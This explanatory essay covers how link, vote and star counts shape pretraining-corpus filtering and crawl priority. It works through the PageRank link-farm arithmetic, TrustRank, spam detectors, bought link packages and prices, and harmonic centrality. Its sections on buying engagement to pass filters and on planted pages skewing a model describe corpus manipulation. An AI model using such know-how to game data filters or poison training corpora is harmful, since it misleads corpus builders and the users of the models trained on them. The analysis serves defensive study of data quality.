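# Content farms, bought popularity and the filtering of pretraining data

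## How training text is filtered and what popularity signals stand for

A large language model learns first from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of that text comes from the open web, much of it through Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has collected billions of pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, examined 47 text generators published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive. The archive is too large for anyone to read, so developers rely on quality filters, the rules and models that decide which crawled documents enter the corpus. Some of these filters use popularity signals, which are counts of the links, votes, stars, likes or visits that a page has drawn from other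 people. The rationale is that people link to and vote for things worth reading, but sellers will also supply any of these counts for money.

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) use the term "quality filter" in *Dolma*, their paper on an open corpus of three trillion tokens, but object to it because readers take it as a judgment of how informative a text is. Hugging Face, the company behind the FineWeb corpus, uses a more practical test, in which text is of lower quality if a model trained on it does worse. Training value means quality in this practical sense, and a page that readers love may have little of it.

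### One page, from crawl to corpus

A crawler has to fetch a web page, such as a hobbyist's guide to rebuilding a bicycle hub, before the page can become training text. According to Baack, Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion known addresses in August 2023, but a single crawl fetches only three to five billion. Common Crawl sets a site's crawl priority, which determines when and how often the site is visited, largely by how close it is to all other sites through links. If hardly anyone links to the hobbyist's site, the crawler may never fetch the guide.

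The crawler brings back HTML, in which the instructions for the hub sit among menus, cookie notices and advertisements. An extraction program tries to keep the main text and drop the rest. The choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark in which researchers train identical models on differently filtered text, models trained on the output of two dedicated extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model trained on Common Crawl's own ready-made text scored 20.7.

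A small classifier then predicts each page's language. Soldaini and colleagues kept only pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of their web data by size. Next, rule-based filters remove pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages that contain common spam phrases or come from blocklisted addresses. The rules and the language check together cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion for *Olmo 3* (2025), a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built much of Dolma.

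The rules are crude. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that a traditional rule set kept only 32.6% of their documents, while their own loosened version kept 87.3%. A rule meant to catch garbled pages had been discarding mathematics because formulas contain too few letters. The rules also miss a lot, including the hub page, and would pass a fluent advertisement for hubs, because they check surface features and cannot reliably tell an incoherent argument from a sound one.

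Next comes deduplication. Exact copies are easy, because identical documents produce identical fingerprints, and this step alone took the *Olmo 3* pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Near copies need a method called MinHash. In the version that Hugging Face used, the program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and computes 112 numbers from them. For any one of these numbers, the chance that two documents agree equals their similarity *s*: the runs they share, divided by all the runs that occur in either. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and flags a pair of documents when all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of a flag is therefore

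1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. Two pages that share a skeleton but differ in enough of their words will usually slip through.

The last filter is often a quality classifier, a model trained to tell a reference set of good examples from ordinary web pages. *DataComp-LM* trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web text, and kept the 10% of pages that scored highest. For Hugging Face's educational filter, a large language model graded some 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier was trained to predict those grades. Hugging Face then removed every page that scored below 3, which was 92% of the dataset. The order of these steps varies from team to team. Li and colleagues, for instance, remove exact copies before they apply any rules.

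### Where popularity gets in

Links can influence the first step, choosing which pages to crawl. Someone who buys links to a site may get more of its pages fetched, though each page still has to pass the later filters. Even if none pass, they can still do some damage, because a crawl fetches a limited number of pages and the junk takes the place of others.

Votes can enter through the reference set. Half of the reference set in *DataComp-LM* consists of synthetic instructions and answers, and the other half comes from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer questions in plain language. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the pipeline selects the answers with the most karma, Reddit's tally of votes. The hub page has no karma, but the classifier scores it by how closely it resembles text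 that does. Bought votes at this stage would affect the filtering of the whole corpus, but only very slightly. If they put a hundred answers among the roughly 200,000 good examples, those answers would make up one example in 2,000.

The simplest way to filter by popularity is a direct threshold. Soldaini and colleagues drop Reddit comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and code from GitHub repositories with few or no stars. The vote threshold had a precedent in WebText, an earlier corpus that OpenAI built from pages linked on Reddit. With a threshold like this, a few purchased votes can determine whether a particular item is kept, and the buyer doesn't need to influence anything else.

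A signal can also determine how often a text appears in training, not just whether it appears. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) mixed text from the best-connected sites with text from the periphery in chosen proportions. *Olmo 3* repeated its best-scoring web text up to seven times, using scores from a classifier trained partly on text from the same Reddit forum.

People copy and keep text they find useful, and *Olmo 3* treats a high duplicate count as a weak sign of quality. Hugging Face found evidence for this by accident. When it removed from a 2013 crawl everything that also appeared in later crawls, a model trained on the remaining tenth was worse than one trained on the nine tenths it had removed. *Olmo 3* still deletes duplicates, because models generally learn more per token from deduplicated text and soon stop gaining from repeats of the same document. Deleting them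 also makes it possible to repeat only the text that its classifier scores highest.

### Farms, aggregators and bought attention

A *content farm* is an operation that publishes many cheap pages to earn advertising money or search traffic. For example, a site might have 5,000 short articles, each titled with a phrase that people type into search engines. The articles might cover topics as unrelated as descaling kettles and the lifespan of hamsters, produced by people who know little about either.

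An *aggregator* is a site made up mostly of text copied or templated from elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe tax-rate pages that differ only in the figures for each jurisdiction, and salary calculators that repeat the same template for each state. Some clusters of these pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents and remained intact after near-duplicate removal.

*Boilerplate* is text that recurs across pages, and respectable sites contain a lot of it. Soldaini and colleagues give the example of the byline under every article by the same journalist.

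*Purchased engagement* means votes, stars, likes, links or visits that someone is paid to supply to make a thing look popular. For example, a developer might buy 500 stars so that a week-old project seems established. Whether engagement was purchased affects the count but does not determine the quality of the text, because a project with purchased stars may be excellent and many content farms have never bought a link.

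Buyers of popularity want different things. Sites funded by advertising want links, because links raise their rank in search engines, which bring them visitors. Other sites want to sell products. Common Crawl's director told Baack about "domain parks", webs of connected spam pages in which a crawler can get stuck until most of what it collects is "junk pages trying to sell you blenders". Software makers and influencers want to look established to customers, employers or investors. Political campaigns and their contractors want an opinion to look widely held. Some publishers have recently begun to write for chatbots, hoping the chatbots will repeat what they publish.

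Apart from this last group, few of these people can have had training corpora in mind. People who bought links in 2011 wanted a place in the search results. Common Crawl was already debating in public that year whether to leave spam in its archive, but the archive became a leading source for language models only after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020.

### A simple model of the signal

All of these cases fit one equation:

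observed signal = response to real quality + ordinary noise + bought part

The response to quality is the attention that a page earns by being good. It may be strong, but if people vote for jokes and ignore manuals, better pages may get little extra attention. Noise includes the hour of posting, the headline and the luck of being read by someone famous. The bought part is zero for most pages.

Suppose a filter admits pages with at least 10 votes. The numbers here are invented.

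| Page | Response to quality | Noise | Bought | Observed | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub guide, lucky | 9 | +3 | 0 | 12 | yes |
| Hub guide, unlucky | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 | no |
| Thin advertisement | 2 | +1 | 0 | 3 | no |
| Thin advertisement, after a purchase | 2 | +1 | 7 | 10 | yes |

The advertisement is seven votes short. If a vote costs 50 cents, the gap costs $3.50 to close, and if admission is worth $5 to the owner, the owner buys. At a dollar a vote the bill would be $7 and the owner would leave it. In general a page buys its way in when

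price per vote × (threshold − honest votes) < value of admission

Economists and computer scientists study this problem under the name of strategic classification. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) states the same condition in general form: people change their data only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that the standard version also assumes people know the decision rule perfectly. That assumption is strong in most settings but reasonable for open corpora, because their builders publish their thresholds.

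The obvious defence is to raise the threshold from 10 votes to 19, since at these prices nobody can profitably buy more than nine. A page with 10 honest votes can still reach 19 for $4.50, but a page with nine would have to spend the full $5 and would gain nothing. The filter then admits the same pages as it did before anyone cheated. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves the general result for linear decision rules. It also shows that only those just below the threshold move, and that they move exactly to it. Under the original threshold, a suspiciously large number of pages with exactly 10 votes would therefore be a sign of buyers who knew the rule.

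For training text, though, this defence works only if people who write good pages buy votes too. The lucky hub guide, with its 12 honest votes, would now need to buy seven more, and a hobbyist who has never heard of a pretraining corpus is not going to do that. The higher bar therefore excludes the guide while still admitting pages whose owners are willing to pay.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, suggest instead that a decision-maker commit in advance to using data less than its apparent accuracy would justify. This leads to better decisions in their model because data becomes less informative the more strongly decisions depend on it. For a corpus builder, this would mean letting votes slightly change a page's chance of inclusion without deciding the outcome.

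Neither remedy does much about the most common kind of buyer, such as a shop that buys 500 votes to climb a forum's front page. Its page enters the corpus as a side effect of that purchase. Admission costs the shop nothing extra and may be worth nothing to it, so the inequality doesn't affect its decision to buy. The page's vote count also won't fall right at the corpus builder's threshold, because the seller sized the package for some other target.

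### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

A claim that a popularity signal is manipulated concerns only the part that was bought. Investigators can establish manipulation by catching the sellers, buying from them, or finding accounts that behave as no real crowd would. Even overwhelming evidence of manipulation doesn't show whether the pages reached a training corpus.

A separate claim is that popularity responds only weakly to quality, which would make it a weak guide to training value even when everyone is honest. For links, there is experimental evidence. In *DataComp-LM*, a model trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank, Google's original link score, scored 26.1, while one trained on the same pool without that filter scored 27.5. Badoni and colleagues got 39.6% with a close relative of PageRank and 39.8% with random selection, but an even mixture of central and peripheral sites did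 better than both, at 41.4%. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls that visited the most central sites first. Using classifiers to measure quality, he found that these crawls collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawls in random order. Perfect knowledge of each site would have given 4 to 8 times as many.

These experiments used the web's links as they were, including bought ones, so they tested honest and bought popularity together. But the most central sites in the data of Badoni and colleagues include Facebook, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn, which didn't need link farms to become central. So even honest popularity can, it seems, be a poor guide for filtering training text.

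The claim that manipulation has harmed a model is the hardest of the three to establish, and it does not follow from the other two. A later filter may remove a page whose popularity was bought, the page may be decent text, or there may be too few such pages to affect the model. A proper test would train two models in the same way, one on a corpus that includes pages that got in on purchased engagement and the other on the same corpus with ordinary pages in their place. Hugging Face ran paired comparisons of this sort for its filtering steps, so the method exists. But neither *DataComp-LM* nor Badoni and colleagues separated bought links from earned ones, and Ostendorff trained no models. The choice of evaluation would also matter, because an average over 23 general benchmarks would probably not change if planted pages taught a model one false claim about one brand of blender.

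## Link farms built against PageRank

Google's PageRank rates a page by the links that lead to it. By 2003 site owners were building pages just to raise that rating. Computer scientists have since worked out how much such pages can raise it and tested several ways of catching them, mostly for search engines. Their results matter for training text because a corpus builder who ranks pages by links relies on a score that people have had a commercial reason to fake for more than twenty years. Common Crawl uses a different link score, harmonic centrality, but computes it from the same kind of web graph, a map of which pages or sites link to which others.

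### How the score works

Imagine a reader who wanders the web at random. On each page the reader usually clicks one of the links, but sometimes gives up and jumps to any page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the reader spends there. For a web of *N* pages, the score of page *i* is

*p*(*i*) = *c* × Σ *p*(*j*) / *L*(*j*) + (1 − *c*) / *N*

The sum runs over every page *j* that links to page *i*, and *L*(*j*) is the number of links on page *j*. The damping factor *c*, usually 0.85, is the probability that the reader clicks instead of jumping. As long as every page links somewhere, the average score is 1/*N*. A page with 100 times the average score and ten links passes 8.5 times the average score through each link.

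A link from a prominent page counts far more than a link from an obscure one, so PageRank is harder to fake than a plain count of links. But the last term gives every page a small score, (1 − *c*)/*N*, even if nothing links to it, and anyone can make new pages. A link farm, a group of pages or sites created to link to a target, collects these small scores and passes them to the target.

### What a thousand pages gain

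Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best layout for a farm with one target and *k* boosting pages. Each boosting page has a single link, which goes to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Suppose first that nobody outside links to the farm. A boosting page then receives one *k*th of what the target passes on, plus the minimum score:

*b* = *c* × *p* / *k* + (1 − *c*) / *N*

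The target receives everything that the *k* boosting pages pass on, plus its own minimum:

*p* = *c* × *k* × *b* + (1 − *c*) / *N*

Putting the first equation into the second gives

*p* = *c*² *p* + (1 − *c*)(1 + *ck*) / *N*

and because 1 − *c*² equals (1 − *c*)(1 + *c*), this simplifies to

*p* = (1 + *ck*) / (*N*(1 + *c*))

With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, the target's score is 851/1.85, or 460 times that of the average page. The calculation doesn't depend on the pages' content. If the target didn't link back to the boosting pages, its score would be only about 128 times the average, because none of the score it passed on would return.

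Links from outside the farm bring in more. Say that they would give the target a score of *r* if it had no farm. The target passes 85% of *r* to the boosting pages, which pass 85% of that back, so *c*² of the original amount returns. Then *c*² of that returns, and so on. The total is

*r* (1 + *c*² + *c*⁴ + …) = *r* / (1 − *c*²)

which is about 3.6 times *r*. The number of boosting pages has dropped out, so a single page that trades links with the target is enough to get the whole multiplier.

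This makes a good outside link valuable to a farm. The link described earlier, from a page with 100 times the average score and ten links, would add 8.5 times the average to a page standing alone. It would add about 31 times the average to the target of a farm, the same gain as 67 extra boosting pages. The farm's owner should therefore buy the link if it costs less than those pages.

Owners can also cooperate. Two owners with 1,000 boosting pages each can delete the links from their targets back to the boosting pages and link the two targets to each other. This raises each target's score from 460 to 851 times the average, and each owner adds only one link. The boosting pages keep only their minimum score, and the rest circulates between the targets.

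The owners of a larger group of farms have to decide which target pages link to which. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages each. If every target links to every other, all ten scores rise, and the smallest farm gains the most. If the targets link in a ring, the largest farm scores lower than it would alone, so its owner might leave or charge the others for staying.

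It is less certain how closely real farms followed these plans. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a trade writer's reaction to the analysis, objects that good link spammers no longer connect their own pages but instead get links from as many pages as possible. The writer had not yet read the whole paper, which allows for untidy farms and links from outside. But the writer correctly identified the weakness of a tidy farm, which is that its shape is easy to recognise.

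Link manipulation worked on plain PageRank. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) cites an earlier ranking of 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there through link manipulation.

### Recognising the shape

The easiest defence is to look for regularity. Programs generate most large farms, so thousands of pages may have exactly the same number of links. Across the whole web, link counts follow a smooth curve, and one team found that most of the pages behind an unexpected spike in that curve were spam. An owner can evade this check by varying the farm's layout, which loses only a little PageRank.

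Another test compares the total score of a group of pages with what pages outside the group contribute to it. In a well-built alliance, the targets hold about 1/(1 − *c*), or 6.7, times what the boosting pages contribute. Varying the layout of the boosting pages doesn't hide this. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that bloggers who often link to one another can produce the same ratio. This is a serious drawback for a corpus builder, who has little reason to delete hobbyists' pages just because they read and link to each other's work.

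### Starting from trusted sites

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) removed the minimum score that link farms depend on. TrustRank uses the PageRank equation, except that the wandering reader jumps only to a short list of sites that a person has checked. If there are *S* trusted sites, each receives (1 − *c*)/*S* from the jumps and every other site receives nothing. Trust then spreads through links, shrinking at each step and dividing among the links on each page. A farm that no chain of links connects from a trusted site scores zero, however many pages it has.

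The method assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones, and it needs a reliable list of good sites to start from. To find sites from which trust would spread widely, the team reversed every link in the web graph and ran PageRank on the result, using the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. The index held several billion pages, which the team grouped into 31 million sites. Spam dominated the top of the ranking because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a catalogue of the web, to look like useful hubs or to attract links. From the top 25,000 sites, the team kept the roughly 7,900 that at least one major web directory listed. They inspected 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178, all run by an identifiable organization such as a university, company or government agency.

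For the test they sorted all sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom group had five million. They drew 50 sites from each group, and one of the authors judged all 1,000. Of these, 748 were usable, including 135 spam sites.

Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the sites were regrouped by TrustRank, the top five groups had virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average.

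That is a good result for a search engine, which needs to get the first page of results right, but it is much less impressive for a filter on training text. If a corpus builder had kept the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sampled sites that got through would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and the filter would have discarded 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they also had zero trust, though they could easily have included useful pages such as a hobbyist's guide to bicycle hubs.

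The same researchers later reversed the method to find farms instead of good sites. For each site, they subtracted the part of its PageRank that came from known good sites. The remainder, as a share of its total PageRank, is the site's relative spam mass. In the earlier example, a target with 1,000 boosting pages and one good outside link has a score about 491 times the average. The farm contributes 460 of that, so the target's relative spam mass is 94%. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that the method flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites and that about 95% of those were targets of very large farms.

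This is a better tool for cleaning a corpus, but it works only on sites with a high PageRank. An honest page that nobody links to also has a relative spam mass of 100%, because its whole score is the minimum that every page gets.

### Working back from spam

Anti-TrustRank (2006) starts with known spam pages and passes distrust backwards along links, from each page to the pages that link to it. If good pages rarely link to spam, a page that does is probably spam itself. The method reverses the web graph and runs PageRank with every random jump going to a known spam page.

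Anti-TrustRank's designers tested it on 18.5 million pages from a 2002 crawl of the .uk domain. Checking pages by hand would have taken too long, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a string such as "viagra" or "casino". This labelled 0.28% of the pages as spam. With 40 starting pages, Anti-TrustRank identified spam more precisely than TrustRank did, and the spam it found had on average more than six times the PageRank of the spam TrustRank found. However, the starting pages were chosen with the same word list as the labels, so the test may partly have measured how often casino pages link to other casino pages. Honest sites can also pick up distrust, since a forum whose moderators miss a few spam comments will link to spam.

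SpamRank, from 2005, needs no labels. It uses random walks to find each page's supporters, the pages that contribute noticeably to its PageRank. A legitimate page tends to have many supporters with low PageRank, fewer with medium PageRank and a handful with high PageRank, in a fairly regular progression. The supporters of a link farm's target page have more similar PageRanks. SpamRank sorts the supporters by PageRank, measures how well their distribution fits the expected progression, and penalizes them if the fit is poor. Finally, it runs PageRank with random jumps only to penalized pages, which gives the highest scores to the pages they promote.

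The test used 31 million pages from the .de domain, crawled in April 2004, and a hand-labelled sample of 910. Many of the pages with the highest SpamRank were spam, but more than half were not. Most of the false alarms were forums, online shop catalogues and document archives, where templates link every page to many others, as a link farm does. A search engine can rank some of these lower without much harm, but a corpus builder who deleted them would lose discussions and documents that a model could learn from.

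Even people found the labelling difficult. When several of the designers judged the same 100 pages, they agreed poorly, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about pages that earn commission by sending shoppers to other sites, and about groups of sites that link heavily to one another.

### Judging a site by its neighbours

Castillo and colleagues combined evidence from links and page text, then added what they knew about each site's neighbours. They used WEBSPAM-UK2006, a public collection that researchers in Milan crawled from the .uk domain in May 2006. It contains 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 hosts, each roughly one website.

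Volunteers spent about five minutes inspecting each host, and at least two of them judged each of the 2,725 hosts that people labelled "normal" or "spam". The organisers labelled another 3,106 hosts normal without inspection because they belonged to universities, schools, the government, the health service, the police or the military. More than half of these labels therefore came from the address alone, so a classifier might learn to recognise institutions rather than honesty.

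For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts that linked to them were also spam. For more than 75% of normal hosts, the share that were spam was under 20%. Outgoing links were less informative because spam hosts also linked to normal hosts.

The classifier first computed 140 link measures and 96 text measures for every host. A group of decision trees then voted on whether the host was spam. Their training penalised missing a spam host 30 times as heavily as wrongly flagging a normal one. This method found 78.7% of the spam and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the normal hosts. Next, the program averaged the predictions for each host's neighbours, added that average as a new measure and retrained the trees. After two rounds it found 88.4% of the spam and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the normal hosts. The team measured all these rates on hosts that were not used in training.

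Because normal hosts outnumber spam hosts, even these seemingly low error rates produce many false alarms. The team's combined accuracy score, an F-measure of 0.763, implies that about one flagged host in three was normal. On a crawl where only 2% of hosts were spam, the same error rates would mean that nearly four in five flagged hosts were normal. The team notes that a user can reduce false alarms by changing how heavily training penalizes each kind of error, but the classifier will then miss more spam.

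The older methods also did worse on this collection than on an earlier public one. A classifier using only link measures fell from 0.879 to 0.659, and one using only text fell from 0.877 to 0.683. The collections differ in more than their dates, so these drops don't prove that spammers had adapted. Castillo and colleagues conclude only that spam in the newer data is harder to tell from everything else. Gan and Suel (2007) warned in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure* that spammers answer every new defence with a new technique.

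### Links from sites that look real

Spammers can get around a defence that ignores link farms and trusts established sites by getting links from those sites. They were already posting links on unmoderated message boards in 2004. They also set up "honey pots", such as copies of Unix manuals with hidden links to spam, so that honest people would link to the manuals and pass some trust on to the spam.

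By the late 2010s, a buyer could order such links from a catalogue. For *Purchased Fame* (2019), Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues bought 12 packages of links for a total of $427. Three of the four cheapest, at $6 each, consisted wholly or mainly of links in fake user profiles on existing websites, including university and government sites. Most of the more expensive packages placed links on private blog networks, which are sets of websites that a link seller owns and disguises as ordinary blogs.

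The seller often starts with an expired domain, a web address that its previous owner has stopped paying for. Other sites may still link to the address, and search engines may still treat it as reputable. The seller puts a blog on it and adds a post of several hundred words for each customer, with a link to the customer's site in the text. Some sellers pay writers for the posts, while others use programs that reword existing articles.

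The prices show what each approach costs the buyer:

| What the buyer does | What it gets around | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a regular link farm | Plain PageRank | Domains, hosting and time |
| Varies the farm's layout | Searches for identical link counts | Some lost PageRank |
| Pays for profiles on real sites | TrustRank, if trust reaches the profile pages | $6 for 26 to 74 links |
| Pays for posts on a blog network | TrustRank, if trusted sites still link to the old domain; also checks for thin text | Usually about $5 to $8 a link |

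The entries for TrustRank are inferred from how the method works, because none of these studies tested it on purchased links. A link buyer can still benefit from a farm, because TrustRank removes the minimum scores of the boosting pages but leaves the multiplier of 3.6 on any trust that comes in from outside. A buyer with one link from a trusted page and one other page to trade links with keeps the full multiplier.

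Van Goethem and colleagues prepared 12 test sites to see whether the packages worked. They registered expired domains, restored old versions of the sites from the Internet Archive and left them untouched for at least four months before ordering the links. They then spent three months checking each site's position for three searches a day on Google and Bing.

On Google, the sites given expensive packages showed no apparent improvement, and two of them fell. Google may have recognised the sellers and penalised their customers, as it did in 2013 when it uncovered a network named Anglo Rank. On Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place, with packages that cost $6, $30, $30 and $59. The study had no comparison sites without purchased links, and the team says that 12 packages are too few for general conclusions. A corpus builder who computes plain PageRank from a public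 web graph does not have either company's private countermeasures.

Blog networks have to link to their customers, whatever else they hide, and the researchers used these links to find more networks. They began with 50 network sites that had linked to their test sites, collected the other sites that these linked to, and searched for more sites linking to the same places. They labelled 1,027 sites from this search by hand and found that 252 belonged to blog networks. Repeating the search from those 252 produced 52,777 new candidates.

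A first classifier used features of each site, such as how many words the links contained and how popular the linked sites were. It found 73.8% of the network sites in the labelled data, and 87.7% of the sites it flagged were network sites. A second classifier also used the links among likely networks and likely customers, and both figures rose above 98%. It flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 candidates. The team checked a tenth of the results by hand and found six mistakes among the flagged sites it checked (1.7%) and none among the rest.

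This method detected blog networks better than any of the earlier ones, but its task was easier because every candidate was already linked to a possible customer of a known seller. For the same reason, the 6.7% that the classifier flagged can't be used to estimate how common blog networks are on the web. The search also can't find a seller who shares no customers with those already found, and the team expects it to miss networks in a different price range from the packages the team bought.

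For training text, the posts may matter as much as the links. The typical network site averaged 833 words a page, compared with 395 for the other sites, because search guides recommend long articles. Rule-based filters would pass a well-written post, so posts written to carry links could enter a pretraining corpus as ordinary articles, while the links raised a customer's rank.

### What the old labels are worth to a corpus builder

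Researchers can still use WEBSPAM-UK2006 to test a link score by running it on the collection's web graph and counting how many known spam hosts rank near the top. They can also test a text filter by running it on the pages and comparing the shares of spam and normal hosts that remain. The collection is public, whereas most earlier studies of web spam used data that nobody else could check.

But the labels record whether a site tried to deceive a search engine, not whether its text would help a model. The clearest examples are the honey pots, such as a copied Unix manual with hidden links. That page is spam by any search engine's definition, but once an extraction program has removed the links, only the manual is left. Conversely, the TrustRank paper counted 13 sites as good because they showed no sign of spamming, even though they had no useful content and merely served as targets for banner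 advertisements. These studies were all about search, and none of them trained a language model on such pages.

Both collections are also old. The WEBSPAM crawl covers one country's domain in 2006, before blog networks were common and long before language models could write the posts. *Purchased Fame* is more recent, but its crawl dates from September 2017. A score that does well on either collection may miss newer kinds of spam.

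Old labels can also become wrong in a predictable direction, as normal hosts turn into spam. A host that volunteers marked as normal in 2006 may have built up good links over the years and then closed, and link sellers look for addresses like that. A corpus builder who uses the old list as a set of trusted sites without checking who owns each one now may end up trusting some that belong to a blog network.

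## Common Crawl's link-based ranking of websites

Common Crawl has to decide which sites to visit and how many pages to fetch from each. Until 2016 it depended mainly on lists of addresses that other organisations donated, and one of the most important donors was the search engine start-up blekko. IBM bought blekko in 2015, and donations dwindled. A crawler can find new pages by following every link, but this tends to lead it into link spam, so Common Crawl began to rank sites by harmonic centrality. Its main crawl engineer told Baack that the organisation chose this score because it seemed better than others at avoiding spam.

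### How harmonic centrality works

A site has a high harmonic centrality if readers can reach it from many other sites in a few clicks. The score of site *x* is

*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*y*, *x*)

The sum runs over every other site *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links needed to get from *y* to *x*. A site one link away adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *x* adds nothing.

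Suppose that 10 million sites link directly to a hub and another 20 million can reach it in two links. The hub's score is 10 million plus half of 20 million, or 20 million. If a new site's only incoming link is from the hub, those sites need one more link to reach it, so its score is half of 10 million plus a third of 20 million, or about 11.7 million.

| Site | Score |
|---|---|
| The hub | 20 million |
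| New site with one link from the hub | 11.7 million |
| New site with one link from the site above | 8.3 million |
| New site with links from 1,000 isolated new sites | 1,000 |

If the owner of the site with a score of 11.7 million also builds 1,000 isolated sites that link to it, the score rises by 1,000, or less than 0.01%. In the earlier example, 1,000 boosting pages gave their target 460 times the average PageRank. The effect is much smaller here because each farm site adds at most 1 point, while the hub's link adds a half or a third of a point for each of 30 million sites.

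One central link is therefore worth far more than a farm, but further central links are worth much less. Suppose the new site gets a link from another hub, and the 10 million sites linking to that hub were previously three clicks away. They are now two clicks away, so each adds 1/2 instead of 1/3. The total gain is about 1.7 million, a seventh of the gain from the original link.

A buyer doesn't need a link from the hub, because a link from a site one step away gives a score of 8.3 million, 71% of what a direct link gives. The private blog networks and cheap profile links described earlier might supply one for a few dollars. Common Crawl's web graph merges all the pages of a site into one point, so a link in a forgotten profile on a university's site counts as a link from the whole university, as long as the crawler has fetched the profile page. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems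 to have tested it with purchased links.

Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, tested well-known link scores against three requirements, and only harmonic centrality met them all. One requires that a new link to a page always raise the page's score, which is reasonable in a network without manipulation but also guarantees link buyers a higher score. None of the three requirements concerns spam, so Common Crawl's reason for preferring harmonic centrality needs other evidence.

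### From score to crawl priority

For each known address, Common Crawl's database records a score, the date of the last fetch and whether the fetch succeeded. According to Baack, every page starts with the score of its domain. The program then adds points to pages that the crawler has never fetched or has not fetched recently, and subtracts points from others. It adjusts the score threshold for selection until the selection reaches the maximum size of the crawl.

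A domain's score also limits how many of its pages the crawler may take. A well-linked domain is therefore more likely to be included and can have more pages in the crawl. About half of the addresses in each crawl are ones the crawler has fetched before.

This process is almost entirely automatic. Staff intervene only to deal with spam, mainly to keep the crawler out of the traps described earlier.

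### The spam hosts of 2017

Common Crawl (2017) published its first in-house web graph, with 385 million hosts, in May 2017. It said that spam had less influence on harmonic centrality than on other scores, but gave no figures. In November, Nagel (2017) announced a graph with 5.1 billion hosts in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* and reported that link spam might account for at least half of them.

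A host is a full site name, such as forum.example.com, and a domain is the part that someone pays to register, such as example.com. The owner of a domain can create any number of hosts under it for free. Nagel identified 300,000 spam domains with 2.25 billion hosts, an average of 7,500 each and 44% of all hosts in the graph. But only 70,000 of these domains appeared in the October crawl, where they made up 0.3% of the 26 million domains and supplied 56 million of the 3.6 billion pages (1.6%).

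Most of the spam hosts can't have influenced any site's score. The crawler can have fetched at most 56 million of them in October, since each fetched host supplies at least one page. Common Crawl knew about most of the others only from links to them. The graph contains no links from hosts the crawler hasn't visited, so these hosts add nothing to the centrality of the sites they promote until they are crawled.

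It matters whether the score counts domains or hosts. At 7,500 hosts each, about 1,300 domains are enough for 10 million hosts. If the crawler fetched all those hosts, they would add 10 million to a target's score if each host counted separately, nearly doubling the 11.7 million in the example, but only about 1,300 if the score counted domains.

Few of the spam domains got into the October crawl, but those that did had 800 pages each on average, compared with about 137 for other domains. In response, Common Crawl began penalising pages from the domains on its list.

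Harmonic centrality may not be the reason the overall share of spam was low. Common Crawl didn't run a parallel crawl with another ranking, and the count covers only spam that Nagel had recognised. The figures are also nine years old, and much of today's spam may look different.

### Comparing ways to rank domains

*Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* (Cui, Sparkman and colleagues, 2018) more directly compares link scores by how well they keep spam away from the top of a crawler's list. The top matters most because crawlers spend much of their effort there. The paper estimates that 1,000 leading domains supplied 18% of the pages in Google's 2008 index.

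They used two large academic crawls. IRLbot had downloaded 6.3 billion pages in the summer of 2007 on a single server, and ClueWeb09 had collected a billion pages in early 2009. For each crawl the team built a graph of registered domains, ranked the domains in four ways, and opened the top 1,000 of each ranking in a browser to look for spam. The results for IRLbot were:

| Score | What it measures | Spam domains in the top 1,000 | Highest-ranked spam |
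|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Share of a random reader's time | About 40 | Top 10 |
| OPIC | One round of PageRank | About 40 | Top 10 |
| In-degree | Domains that link directly | 9 | 25th |
| Supporters | Domains exactly two links away | 1 | 718th |

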